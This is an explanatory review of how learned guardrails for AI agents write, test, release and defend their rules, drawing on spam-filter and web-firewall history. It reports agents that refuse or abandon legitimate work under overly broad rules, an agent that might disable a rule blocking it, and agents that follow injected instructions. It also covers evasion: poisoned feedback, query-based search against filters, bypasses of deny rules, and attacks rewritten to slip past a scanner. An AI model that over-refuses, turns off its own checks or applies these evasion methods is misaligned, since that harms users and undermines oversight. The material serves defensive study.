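A policy written in words doesn't need a predicate for every way to delete a file, but the system still has to decide which policies to keep. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision to the guardrail's own model. It keeps a checklist for each kind of action. When the agent proposes an action, one copy of the model retrieves the checks for similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. Another copy deletes checks that seem redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work, and runs the rest. For example, it can use a tool to check whether moving a file would overwrite another one. The system then saves the revised checklist to memory. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail stopped every prompt injection in a test on operating-system tasks and allowed 95.6% of the harmless actions. However, nobody tells the system whether its earlier decisions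 were right, so it can learn from wrong decisions as if they were correct. Weaker models were also sensitive to the order of the cases. When the team shuffled them, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini averaged 73% and varied by about eight points, while accuracy with Claude stayed close to 99%.

The guardrail in *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) is a fixed language model that answers "allow" or "refuse", with changing policies in its prompt. At the end of each day, a larger model reads the decisions that users have reported as wrong and writes up to three general policies. A program then merges nearly identical policies. One policy from the privacy tests allowed people in confidential roles to share general or public information, such as the dates of a conference.

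A broad policy will sometimes cover cases that need opposite answers. LiSA finds these by grouping similar reports and checking whether any group contains opposite labels. If one does, LiSA writes a pair of local rules that list the details on which the cases differ. In one group, it was fine to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture if the lecture was about interfaith dialogue, but not if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. When neither a broad policy nor a local rule applies, the guardrail decides as it would have without LiSA.

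Such exceptions can correct only the errors that a broad policy makes by giving the same answer every time. If the policy covers a share *P* of all cases, and the guardrail should refuse a share *η* of those, the policy will be wrong in at least *P* × min(*η*, 1 − *η*) of all cases. For example, if a policy covers 10% of cases and the guardrail should refuse 30% of those, allowing everything gets 3% of all cases wrong, and perfect exceptions would correct that 3%. Exceptions gain nothing if every case under the policy needs the same answer, which is why LiSA writes them only where labels conflict.

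### How much evidence a policy needs

LiSA scores each policy with a cautious estimate of its accuracy, so that a policy that has been right all hundred times it was tested scores higher than one that has been right the only time it was tested. Before there is any evidence, LiSA treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for *θ*, the policy's true accuracy on future cases. After *s* confirmations and *c* contradictions, *θ* follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, which becomes narrower as evidence accumulates. LiSA uses a low quantile of this distribution as the policy's score.

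After *s* confirmations and no contradictions, the probability that *θ* is below *x* is *x*ˢ⁺¹, so the 10% quantile is 0.1 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1). With one confirmation, the quantile is √0.1, or about 0.32, so there is still a 10% chance that the policy is right less than 32% of the time. With ten confirmations, the quantile is about 0.81.

LiSA's default setting is stricter. It shows a policy to the guardrail only if the 5% quantile is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, a policy fails with four confirmations (0.549) and passes with five (0.61). A policy with one contradiction needs seven confirmations, and one with five contradictions needs about 15. The policy on sharing public information ended up with 170 confirmations, two contradictions and a score of 0.964.

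Kim and colleagues prove only that a policy that passes has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. The expected error is usually much lower, at about 14% after five confirmations and no contradictions. But these figures hold only if the counts come from real tests of the policy, and at first they may not. A new policy starts with counts from all of that day's reports, including reports on other subjects. If users report six wrongful refusals in one day and nothing else, any "allow" policy that the model writes that evening starts with six confirmations and passes before it is tested on any new case.

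Local rules don't have to pass this test, because they come from places where the evidence conflicts and the test would remove most of them. One wrong label in a group of similar cases can therefore create an exception, although the guardrail is given the counts for and against that exception.

### LiSA's results with wrong labels

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of test cases, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day and received corrections only for its mistakes. The team then scored it on separate cases, making sure that no scenario had variants in both the feedback and scoring sets. To imitate unreliable users, they flipped some of the reported labels at random.

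The comparison included AGrail and two other memory systems, Synapse and ReasoningBank. Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank retrieves general lessons that a model has drawn from past cases. Both were designed for other tasks, so the team adapted them, and ReasoningBank lost some of its original features. Each score is the average of the F1 for "allow" and the F1 for "refuse".

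| | LiSA | ReasoningBank | Synapse | AGrail | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.891 | 0.857 | 0.818 |
| 10% flipped | 0.933 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.818 |
| 20% flipped | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

With correct labels, LiSA leads ReasoningBank by only 0.026. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the lead grows to 0.060 and ReasoningBank falls behind Synapse. A wrong label does more damage in a system that generalizes, because one bad lesson affects many later decisions, while in Synapse it affects only cases that resemble the original.

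LiSA's two main parts, the local rules and the evidence test, help in different conditions. With correct labels, removing the local rules lowers the score to 0.931, while removing the evidence test barely changes it. With 20% of labels flipped, removing the evidence test lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.854. Replacing the cautious estimate with the plain share of confirmations gives 0.883, because a policy with one lucky confirmation is then rated as perfectly reliable. The choice of model for writing the policies matters about as much as the quality of the labels. With correct labels, using a small model instead of a large one lowers the score to 0.915.

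An attacker, however, could aim every false report at the same policy, whereas random flips fall on unrelated subjects and partly cancel out. LiSA's evidence test gives five matching false reports the same weight as five true ones.

### One incident fits many rules

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent write a new rule after each incident. Developers first describe in plain English what counts as an incident, and the agent checks for one after each relevant tool call. If it finds one, it contains the damage, restores what it can, abandons the task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. The team tested this on 100 coding tasks, 100 robot tasks and 50 browser tasks, running the full set three times. Incidents fell from 54 to six to zero for code, from 67 to five to two for robots, and from eight to one to zero for the browser, with only 26 rules in total. Because each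 round used the same tasks, the result mainly shows that the rules prevent repeats. In a separate test on harmless robot and browser tasks, AIR never mistook one for an incident, but this does not show whether the learned rules would block harmless plans.

How often that would happen depends on how much each rule covers beyond the incident it came from. In one of the team's examples, an agent preparing a report copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The agent's new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. This would prevent similar leaks, but it would also stop someone from backing up a harmless settings file. A rule that named only the leaked file would have fit the incident equally well and allowed the backup, but it would have missed every other sensitive file.

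The emptied Mac allows at least as wide a choice of rules. A rule against the exact command would have prevented that loss and almost nothing else. A rule against deleting the home directory would also cover the November case, in which the agent misnamed a folder, if the rule checked the real target and not just the command's wording. A rule that stopped the October deletion, which started from the root of the file system, would have to protect everything outside the project, and so would block some routine cache clearing. A rule against all deletions would have blocked the cleanup the user had asked for. One harmful deletion isn't enough to show which other deletions would be harmless.

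Models sometimes describe incidents too narrowly or too broadly. When Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write incident descriptions for the robots, one was a warning against putting a metal fork in the microwave, which misses other dangerous objects. Another was that a microwave may cause a fire, which would also cover someone heating a potato.

The logic solver in AutoSpec has the same problem, though less obviously. In the network example, either "reads credentials" or "contacts an external host" is enough to separate the theft from the harmless scripts that Ma and colleagues compare it with, so a solver that prefers the fewest predicates should choose one of these, not both. But a condition with fewer predicates applies to more actions, so preferring simple rules tends to produce broad ones. Broad exceptions carry a different risk, because exempting every script that uses a package manager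 also exempts one that installs malicious software. AutoSpec's final check can reject a rule that is too broad, but only if the labeled traces include harmless actions that the rule would block.

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) try to control how broadly a rule applies through its format. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, if a test exposes a bug, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. It should instead fix the code and rerun the test. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases, keeps the exceptions and restricts no additional legitimate work. They reduced 461 recorded failures to 15 rules this way.

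The rules were tested on 100 new tasks, each run three times and containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the rules also made the agent too cautious. In 19.3% of runs it refused or abandoned legitimate work, which it never did without the rules. This happened even though the rules had a field for exceptions and were only instructions to the agent, with no outside guardrail to enforce them.

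When a rule blocks an action, the logs can't show whether the action would have caused harm. This makes rules that are too broad harder to spot in the logs than rules that are too narrow, so a system that learns mainly from harm will tend to broaden its rules more often than it narrows them.

An incident alone doesn't provide an example of a harmless action that closely resembles the harmful one. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defense that learned from an agent's mistake. The agent had followed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The defense should have learned to ignore membership changes from untrusted content, but it sometimes learned that adding people was unsafe, and the agent began to refuse legitimate requests. Noor and Jiang tried showing the model that writes the rules a similar but legitimate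 request alongside the incident. They also tried checking each new rule against invented legitimate requests before saving it. Both methods substantially reduced the wrongful refusals, but neither eliminated them.

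## How a new rule is tested and put into force

A rule written after one incident can block a lot of legitimate work, so developers want to test it before release. The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin has tested its rules in public for over two decades. Its documentation describes most of the steps an agent guardrail would need, and the project's mistakes are also public.

### From a volunteer's idea to a released rule

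A new SpamAssassin rule starts in its developer's "sandbox", a part of the source code for unfinished rules. Under the scheme in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle*, the developer marks it either as experimental, which keeps it from users, or as a candidate for release.

Volunteers then test the new rule on their own mail. Each night they download the latest rules, run them over messages they have already sorted into spam and "ham" (good mail), and upload a log of the results. The messages can stay on the volunteer's computer, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains. Companies that won't share their agents' traces could test a vendor's rules the same way and send back only the results.

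Apache SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* requires the recipient to check the sorting of every message by hand. Clicks on a "report as spam" button don't count, because some people use the button to get rid of newsletters they signed up for. The mail must also be a representative mix that includes easy spam.

According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a candidate rule must match more than 0.25% of spam and less than 1% of ham (legitimate mail). The ratio *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *s* and *h* are those two percentages, must also be at least 0.95. The developers call these ball-park figures. A sample entry in SpamAssassin's promotion script shows a rule that matches 8.7654% of spam and 0.2056% of ham, which gives a ratio of 0.977. The ratio is usually the hardest test to pass. For example, a rule that matches only 0.25% of spam can match at most about 0.013% of ham.

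The ratio resembles precision, but it is calculated as if spam and ham were equally common. If ten in every million agent actions were harmful, a rule with the match rates in that sample entry would be correct in only about one of every 2,350 alarms, so a guardrail team couldn't use the 0.95 threshold unchanged.

The script normally requires a rule to qualify three days in a row. It exempts brand-new rules to let the project respond to a sudden outbreak, so the rules with the shortest record can also get the least testing.

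Next, a program sets how much each rule counts. Apache SpamAssassin adds up the points of all the rules a message matches and, by default, marks it as spam at 5.0 points. SpamAssassin's *generate-new-scores* script assigns the points with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of scores, keeps the ones that make the fewest mistakes, and varies them to produce the next batch. By default, the script needs at least ten contributors and 150,000 messages each for spam and ham (legitimate mail). It uses spam from the last two months and ham from the last seven years, because a long history of ham helps avoid false positives. Existing scores serve as upper limits, and a new rule with too few matches in recent mail gets zero points.

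SpamAssassin users now receive new rules through an update program that runs separately from software releases. Mason's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* follows an earlier rule that a contributor submitted on May 15, 2004. The project promoted it five days later, but it reached users only in mid-September, with the next version of the software. When Apache SpamAssassin planned the separate updates, it noted that rules were losing effectiveness while they waited for a release.

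The safeguards can also delay corrections to existing rules. The automatic nightly job uses a setting that lowers the minimum to 100,000 messages of each kind, but one run in April 2026 had only 66,682 ham messages. Hardin (2026) explains in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* that the script stopped and the project published no update, not even corrections to existing rules. Hardin proposed reusing the previous scores in such cases. Withdrawing a bad rule shouldn't require as much evidence as adding a new one.

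### The rule that flagged 2010

SpamAssassin's best-known failure came from a rule that raised the spam score of any message dated 2010 or later. When the developers released the rule, a date that far in the future was a good sign that a message was forged. On January 1, 2010, the rule started to match nearly all new mail.

A message that a user posted to a mailing list that day, and that Schaetzl (2010) replied to, shows what happened. The filter had given it 3.4 points for its date. It had also matched a rule about subject lines in capital letters, which must have added the other 1.8 points of its total:

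3.4 + 1.8 = 5.2

The message's score was just over the threshold of 5.0, so SpamAssassin marked it as spam. Without the date rule, it would have scored 1.8 and gone through. Another user in the discussion had no false positives that day because the filter's Bayesian component, which learns from a user's own mail, subtracted points from good messages.

*SAY2K10 Doh* (Mason, 2010) reports that automatic scoring had given the rule 3.5 points, which in effect lowered the threshold for all mail from 5.0 to 1.5. The false positive rate was 2% over the first 13 hours of the year. For comparison, the notes in one version of Apache SpamAssassin's score file give a target of about one false positive in 2,500 good messages, or 0.04%.

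The tests missed the problem because the scores dated from well before 2010. The volunteers' ham can't have included any properly dated messages from that year, so the rule would have looked nearly perfect. More old mail wouldn't have helped, but the tests would have caught the problem if they had included one invented message with a 2010 date.

Someone noticed the flaw more than a year ahead. Mason corrected the rule in the development version but forgot to copy the correction into the version most people used, and nobody else spotted the omission. Afterward, Mason suggested that the scoring program shouldn't give a simple rule so many points unless a person had vetted it.

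### Adding up points or blocking on one match

The date rule matched almost all good mail, but the filter marked only 2% of it as spam because most good messages had fewer than 1.5 points from other rules. In AutoSpec and most other agent guardrails, one match is enough to block an action, so a rule with the same fault would stop nearly everything the agent tried to do.

This also explains why SpamAssassin can use a rule that matches almost 1% of legitimate mail. A match on such a rule is rarely enough by itself to mark a message as spam. In a guardrail that blocks on any single match, the same rule would block almost 1% of legitimate actions, and every other rule would add its own false positives.

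But adding up scores works only if harmful cases tend to match several rules. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes how the Core Rule Set (CRS), an open-source set of rules for firewalls that protect websites, adds five points for a critical match, four for an error, three for a warning and two for a notice. The firewall blocks any request that scores five or more. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a request, so a real one can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack on the web protocol may match only one rule and score five. A threshold of ten would still stop the SQL injection but let the protocol attack through. CRS therefore keeps the threshold at five, so one critical match is enough to block a request, while less severe matches block it only in combination.

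Earlier versions of CRS blocked a request as soon as any rule matched. This is faster and easier to understand, according to OWASP CRS's *Self-Contained Mode*, but the firewall then skips the remaining rules, so the log shows only the first match. That is a real loss for a system that learns from its logs. Stopping at the first match also hides false positives. A developer who corrects the first rule may find that a second one, which had not run before, now blocks the same harmless request.

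For agents, a rule that acts on a single match suits an action that is bad enough by itself and can't be undone, such as deleting the home directory, if the rule is narrow and well tested. Points suit signs that are common in ordinary work but worrying in combination, such as reading a settings file and contacting an unfamiliar server. Few agent developers could fit those points to data as SpamAssassin does, because its script needs at least 100,000 spam messages even at its lower setting. Anthropic had 52 real examples of overeager actions. Most developers would have to set the points by judgment, as CRS does.

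### Guardrail code that models write and audit

When a model writes a rule as code, that code needs testing too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that writes guardrails as short Python programs. If the system flags an agent's action for closer review, a model writes a function that takes the user's request and the proposed action and returns "true" if it detects a risk. If the library already holds a similar tool, the model merges the two.

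EVOLVE then runs the tool in isolation, and an "auditor" model checks its code for ten kinds of security weakness, such as copying private data into a log file. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs it and checks it again, up to three times. If it still fails, EVOLVE discards it. The auditor also makes the final decision about the agent's action, so a match doesn't automatically block the action.

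The audit was necessary because, on average, over 20% of the new tools that DeepSeek's model or OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote had security flaws, even though the models were instructed to avoid such flaws. Auditing cut the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with GPT-4o.

A model judged the flaws, which would be weak evidence alone because EVOLVE repairs each tool until a model approves it. But Yang and colleagues also asked four outside security researchers to check samples without seeing the model's verdicts. The researchers found flaws in 86 of 360 new tools (24%) and 26 of 360 audited ones (7%), so the improvement is real. They agreed with the model on 91% to 98% of the tools, depending on the sample, but agreement was high partly because most tools were sound. The model had passed six of the 26 audited tools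 that the researchers considered flawed.

The audit covers security flaws and logic errors in the code but doesn't include a trial on harmless work, so it can miss false alarms. For example, one of the published tools is meant to prevent command injection, in which an attacker gets the agent to run a command of the attacker's choosing. As written, it would also flag a user who asks the agent to "check my notes" if the agent opens them with `cat notes.txt`, an ordinary command for displaying a file. The combination of the command name, the file type and the word "check" is enough to trigger it.

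The auditor could still overrule the tool. In one test on 252 traces, the tools reduced false alarms overall, raising precision from 63% to 74% while recall stayed at about 98%. However, EVOLVE had built the tools while working through the same traces, so we can't infer much from the test about how often they would interrupt new work.

### Harmless cases that look harmful

The command that displays the notes is a near miss, a harmless action that shares features with the behavior a rule should block. A test set needs many of these. For the deletion rule, they would include clearing a cache inside the home directory, deleting an old project at the user's request, and searching a manual for the text `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

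Ordinary work contains too few near misses to test a rule properly. Suppose 1% of harmless actions are near misses, and a new rule blocks half of these but no other harmless actions. The rule would then block 0.5% of all harmless actions, so a test on 200 chosen at random would miss the problem with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A test on just 20 near misses would miss it with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

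SpamAssassin's policy excludes an important group of near misses, messages from anti-spam mailing lists, because they quote so much spam that they would distort the scores. The developers consider it unrealistic to rewrite the rules around them. This is reasonable for a general mail filter, but the measured false positive rates don't apply to people who discuss spam as part of their job. Security engineers are in a similar position with agents. They may need an agent to read an attack script or search for stolen passwords, and testing without such requests won't show that a rule makes the agent useless to them.

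Developers still need a random sample of ordinary work to estimate how often a rule will interrupt people. They should score this sample separately from the near misses, because the share of near misses that a rule blocks isn't its false positive rate. SpamAssassin's policy similarly warns against building a collection of legitimate email entirely from past false positives.

Past wrongful blocks are a good source of near misses, but developers also have to invent cases that haven't happened yet, as Noor and Jiang did when they checked new rules against made-up legitimate requests. Some are easy to think of after the 2010 bug, such as next year's date, a new version of the operating system, or a home directory in an unusual place.

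### Replay and shadow mode

Developers can test a new rule by replay, which means running it over old records, as in SpamAssassin's nightly trials. AutoSpec also uses replay, and accepts an edit only if it improves F1 on the logged traces. But a person can learn more by reading the cases where the old and new rules disagree. In the invented example of 1,000 actions, the exception for temporary files raised F1, so an automatic check would have approved it. Someone who read the 70 cases where the verdict changed would have found the two extra harmful deletions and could have asked what they destroyed.

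The traces replayed to test a rule should be newer than the incidents that produced it, or the test will mostly measure how well the rule fits those incidents. Even then, replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a new block. It might have found a safe alternative, looked for a way around the rule, or given up on a legitimate task.

Shadow mode runs the rule on live traffic without blocking anything, so it tests the rule on the newest traces possible. OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026) recommends running a new major version of the web firewall rules this way for at least a week before blocking anything. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions in that week and the rule matches none of them, its false positive rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound applies only to similar weeks. An accounting agent might delete old files only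 at the end of the month, and the date rule would have passed a shadow test in any week before January 2010. Like replay, shadow mode can't show how the agent reacts to a block.

netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* recommends a different approach, which is to block from the start and work through the false alarms in several rounds, beginning with the requests that score highest. Administrators who use this method set the threshold extremely high at first, sometimes at 10,000 points, and lower it as they correct the rules. The work can be considerable. With the strictest rules switched on, 10,000 test requests produced more than 28,000 false alarms, since one request can match several rules. A single-match guardrail has no threshold to lower, but its developers could make a new rule ask the user before they let it block.

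### Staged release and rollback

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers, and Windows computers around the world crashed. The cause was a software fault, not a false positive, but the rules had passed several checks that a guardrail team might also rely on.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Rules of this type could set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but the software that applied them received only 20. Nobody had noticed, because every earlier rule and every automated test accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look it up. When one of the new rules required a specific value, the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A separate program had checked the new rules first, but it was also written on the assumption that all 21 values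 would be there.

According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, CrowdStrike relied on the success of four earlier rules of the same type, on its tests from March and on the checking program. The company has since begun to test every new rule in the software that will apply it.

CrowdStrike also now releases new rules in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to successively larger ones. After each stage, the company waits and checks for crashes, slowdowns and sudden jumps in detections, and rolls the rule back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules.

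An agent developer could also release a new rule in stages and watch for a jump in blocked actions or abandoned tasks. Staging is best at catching rules that block too much, because users notice those quickly. A change that loosens a rule may look fine at every stage, since the harm it lets through is rare and may go unnoticed for weeks, so such changes need more testing before release. Staging also takes time, and during an attack, users outside the first group remain unprotected until the rule reaches them.

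Rolling back a rule doesn't undo the harm it has already done. After the CrowdStrike crash, a corrected rule alone couldn't revive computers that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online. SpamAssassin published its corrected date rule within a day, but the fix reached only those who installed the update, and people still had to search their spam folders for lost mail.

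*Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010) gave a one-line setting that reduced the faulty rule's score to zero and left the rest of the filter running. Agent guardrails need a similar switch for each rule, because a user who can't disable one bad rule may turn off all of them. The agent must not have access to the switch, because an agent that treats a blocked action as an obstacle to its task might use it to disable the rule.

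## How attackers probe rules and get around them

The tests described so far use cases that nobody chose with the new rule in mind, but an attacker can keep changing an attack until the rule no longer matches it. This is called evasion. In 2004 and 2005, spam researchers worked out how much effort evasion takes and how much an attacker needs to know. Much of what they found also applies to agents.

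### A small filter and how to beat it

Many spam filters of that period added up a weight for each word in a message and blocked the message if the total was above a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, a word's weight depends on how much more often it appears in spam than in good mail. If "pills" is 20 times as common in spam, its weight is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. Words that are more common in good mail have negative weights. Here is an invented filter with six words:

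| Word | More common in | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| pills | spam, 20 times | +3.0 |
| free | spam, 4 times | +1.4 |
| order | spam, twice | +0.7 |
| meeting | good mail, 5 times | −1.6 |
| attached | good mail, 4 times | −1.4 |
| thanks | good mail, 3 times | −1.1 |

Suppose the filter blocks anything above 2.0. An advertisement with the three spam words scores 5.1. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 3.5. Adding "attached" brings it to 2.1, and adding "thanks" brings it to 1.0, so the advertisement gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

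Most agent guardrails block an action on a single match, so adding harmless words to it wouldn't help an attacker. Attackers can exploit a rule's exceptions, though. If a deletion rule exempts temporary files, an attacker can try to make the target look like one.

### What each change costs the attacker

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message carries a loss for the spammer, such as a longer message or a weaker sales pitch, while delivery brings a fixed gain. The spammer finds the changes with the smallest total loss that get the message past the filter, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain. In the example, the disguise carries a loss of three units if each added word counts as one, so a spammer who gained two units from delivery would give up.

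A filter designer who knows these costs can work out how the spammer would disguise each message, and then reverse the calculation. An ordinary filter estimates how likely a spammer is to write the message *x′* that has just arrived. The improved filter adds up the probabilities of every original message *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x′*:

*P*(*x′* arrives | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam)

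The sum includes *x′* itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message that oddly mixes "pills" and "meeting" then counts as likely spam, because a disguised advertisement would look like that.

The team tested this on 2,412 good messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the improved filter missed 93. The improved filter also blocked no good messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two. A spammer who disguises everything has no reason to send an undisguised advertisement, so a good message that resembles one is less suspicious.

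Disguising messages was harder when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, and it worked less well against the ordinary filter, which missed 408 messages. But the improved filter had more trouble with this attack and missed 164.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew every weight in the filter but didn't expect it to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the improved filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the game never reached a stable state. Words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became signs of good mail again. This differs from ordinary concept drift because the traffic changes in response to the filter. A method that only tracks gradual changes doesn't account for that response.

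### Finding a disguise by trial and error

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, but they can open an account behind the filter and see which test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such queries a spammer needs to find a cheap message that passes. The spammer doesn't have to learn how the whole filter works. It is enough to start with the advertisement, which the filter blocks, and any message that it lets through. The search treats the passing message as a heavily changed version of the advertisement and tries to reduce the number of changes:

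1. Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the message still passes.
2. Try to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one.
3. Repeat until neither step helps.

Lowd and Meek proved that when a filter adds up word weights and every change counts equally, this search never ends with more than twice as many changes as necessary. The main idea is that if the advertisement has to lose *G* points to pass, and the smallest disguise that works uses *m* changes, the best of those changes must remove at least *G*/*m* points.

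Suppose the search has stopped with more than 2*m* changes. Undoing any one of them would get the message blocked, so the others, of which there are at least 2*m*, remove less than *G* points in total. The two weakest of these therefore remove less than *G*/*m* points between them. The search could have replaced both with the best change from the disguise with the fewest changes, so it would not have stopped, which contradicts the assumption. The full proof also covers changes that the two disguises share.

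Lowd and Meek tried the search on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words, the spammer typically needed 34 changes and about 25,000 queries to get past a naive Bayes filter. A maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but learns them differently, typically took 12 changes and 10,000 queries. Across all the tests, the disguise usually took at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and never more than 50% more. But in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the search couldn't start because changing words in the body of the message never changed the filter's verdict.

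Ten thousand queries would be a lot for one message, but a spammer can reuse what they reveal. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many harmless words a spammer would have to add to get half of all blocked spam through:

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Without queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
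| Thorough search | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

A spammer who can't query the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. The best guesses were words that appear often in ordinary English but seldom in spam. The table gives results for the most helpful of four collections of ordinary English, but a spammer couldn't have known in advance which collection would help most. With the least helpful one, the spammer would have needed 257 words against the naive Bayes filter and 735 against the maximum entropy filter.

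Attackers can justify more test queries when the target is larger. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get ten million emails through a spam filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Making the filter give random wrong answers wouldn't help much, since the spammer could repeat each query and use the most common answer.

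An attacker who targets someone else's agent through a web page or an email often learns nothing from a failed attempt, but can subscribe to the same product and practice there. The vendor can limit attempts, much as Codex halts a session after repeated denials, but this doesn't stop an attacker who can download the guardrail and test it privately.

### Retraining and the part that never learned

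The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, so a comparison on old mail alone would have favored it, but it was easier to fool. Word lists from the quick search reduced the amount of spam it blocked by 99.8%, compared with 62.5% for naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 more messages, in which the spam included the added words. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. Retraining was the only defense they found effective, but they didn't let the spammer search for new words afterward. They assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could search.

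Accounts from people who built spam filters suggest that the learned weights held up fairly well. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), adding random or common words without feedback didn't work against naive Bayes. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, called adding random words a waste of time and traced nearly every recent successful attack to the parser, the part that splits a message into words. For example, spammers used images or drew letters out of punctuation marks. The parser's rules were fixed and identical in every copy of the software, so a spammer could find a trick by trial and error and use it against all of them. Zdziarski was promoting a parser that learns, and admitted that nobody knew whether spammers were targeting parsers on purpose.

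Agent guardrails have a similar fixed part, the code that recognizes each action. When a forbidden command was inside a wrapper program, Claude Code's deny rules failed to recognize it, even though it was already on their list. AutoSpec has the same weakness, since people write its predicates, and an attacker who gets past one predicate gets past every rule that relies on it.

### What an attacker has to keep

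A rule is likely to last if changing what it checks would take the attacker more effort than the attack is worth. Wording is usually easy to change. An attacker can rewrite an instruction in another language, or run a deletion from a Python script instead of the shell, to the same effect. But an attacker who steals data has to send it somewhere, and one who wants to destroy files has to remove them. A rule that checks which files an action would remove is therefore much harder to get around than one that looks for `rm`.

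The attacker needs a destination but can use a different one each time. Registering a new web address costs very little, so a blocklist of addresses from past attacks is almost as easy to evade as a list of words. OpenAI's index of public web addresses is harder to evade, because an address that contains someone's private data is unlikely to be in it. But a rule protects only the routes it covers, as the Lockdown Mode bypass showed.

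Rules that check an action's effects can be hard to apply, because the guardrail has to determine what the action will do before it happens. This is easy for a simple deletion but hard for a build script that runs thousands of lines of someone else's code.

### A guardrail that learns from evasions

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, tested a guardrail against an attacker who could read its rules. CAITLYN scans the text an agent receives from web pages, files and tools for prompt injections. Quick pattern-matching scripts check it first, and a language model then checks whatever they let through. When CAITLYN misses an attack, it treats the attack as a counterexample and tries to write a new rule:

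1. A model receives a summary of the missed attack, including its length, its keywords and how random its characters look. It also sees similar older attacks and notes on earlier attempts, but not the text of the missed attack. It proposes up to three rules.
2. A program tests each rule in isolation. The rule must match every missed attack in the batch and flag no more than one of five harmless samples. Another model reviews the rule and suggests improvements.
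3. If no rule passes, the first model tries again, for up to five rounds.
4. A final filter removes rules that match too much ordinary text.

Five harmless samples are too few to reveal most false alarms. A rule that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless text would pass this check about 92% of the time, so the final filter is very important. In the main experiment, CAITLYN made 77 attempts to learn from missed attacks and produced 24 rules, of which the filter kept four.

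Those four rules roughly halved the attack success rate on a set of 200 attacks, 100 of which CAITLYN had available to learn from. The rate fell from 77.0% to 38.5% for the agent OpenClaw, and the results for two other agents, Codex and Hermes, were similar. The improvement came almost entirely from three of the nine types of attack, which went from succeeding nearly every time to almost never. Four other types still succeeded at least 83% of the time, and the last two had never worked, even without a guardrail.

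Liang and colleagues ran a separate test in which CAITLYN learned from one type of attack after another. Its detection rate on 100 attacks it had not learned from rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false alarms. All 14 extra detections belonged to two types of attack. Ten of them were of a type that had never succeeded against any of the three agents, so protection improved less than detection did.

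### Five guesses per attack

To test CAITLYN's scan against an adapting attacker, the team had a model rewrite 113 attacks that the scan had blocked. The model could read the code of the four learned rules. It had up to five tries at each attack, and the only feedback after each try was whether the scan had blocked the new version. Every rewrite had to keep the attacker's target, such as a web address, unchanged.

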